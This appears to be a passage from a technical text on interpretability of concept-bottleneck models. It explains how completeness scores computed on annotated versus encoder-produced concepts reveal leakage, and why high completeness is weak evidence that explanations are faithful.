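A score based on the annotated concepts doesn't have this problem, since the encoder can't change the annotations, but it evaluates only the list of concepts. Computing both scores is more informative. In the example, the difference between 1 and 0.75 shows that the encoder has added a quarter of the label information to the concepts.

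Even without leakage, a high completeness score is weak evidence of faithfulness, because it measures only the information the concepts contain, not whether the network used it. In Koh and colleagues' version of the bird data, every bird of a species has the same attribute values, so a post-hoc explanation based on the legs could carry a lot of information about the species even if the network had used only the wings. In the extreme case of random concepts, enough random mixtures of a network's output, like those Srivastava and colleagues studied, are as complete as the output itself, but a reader would learn nothing about the prediction from their names.
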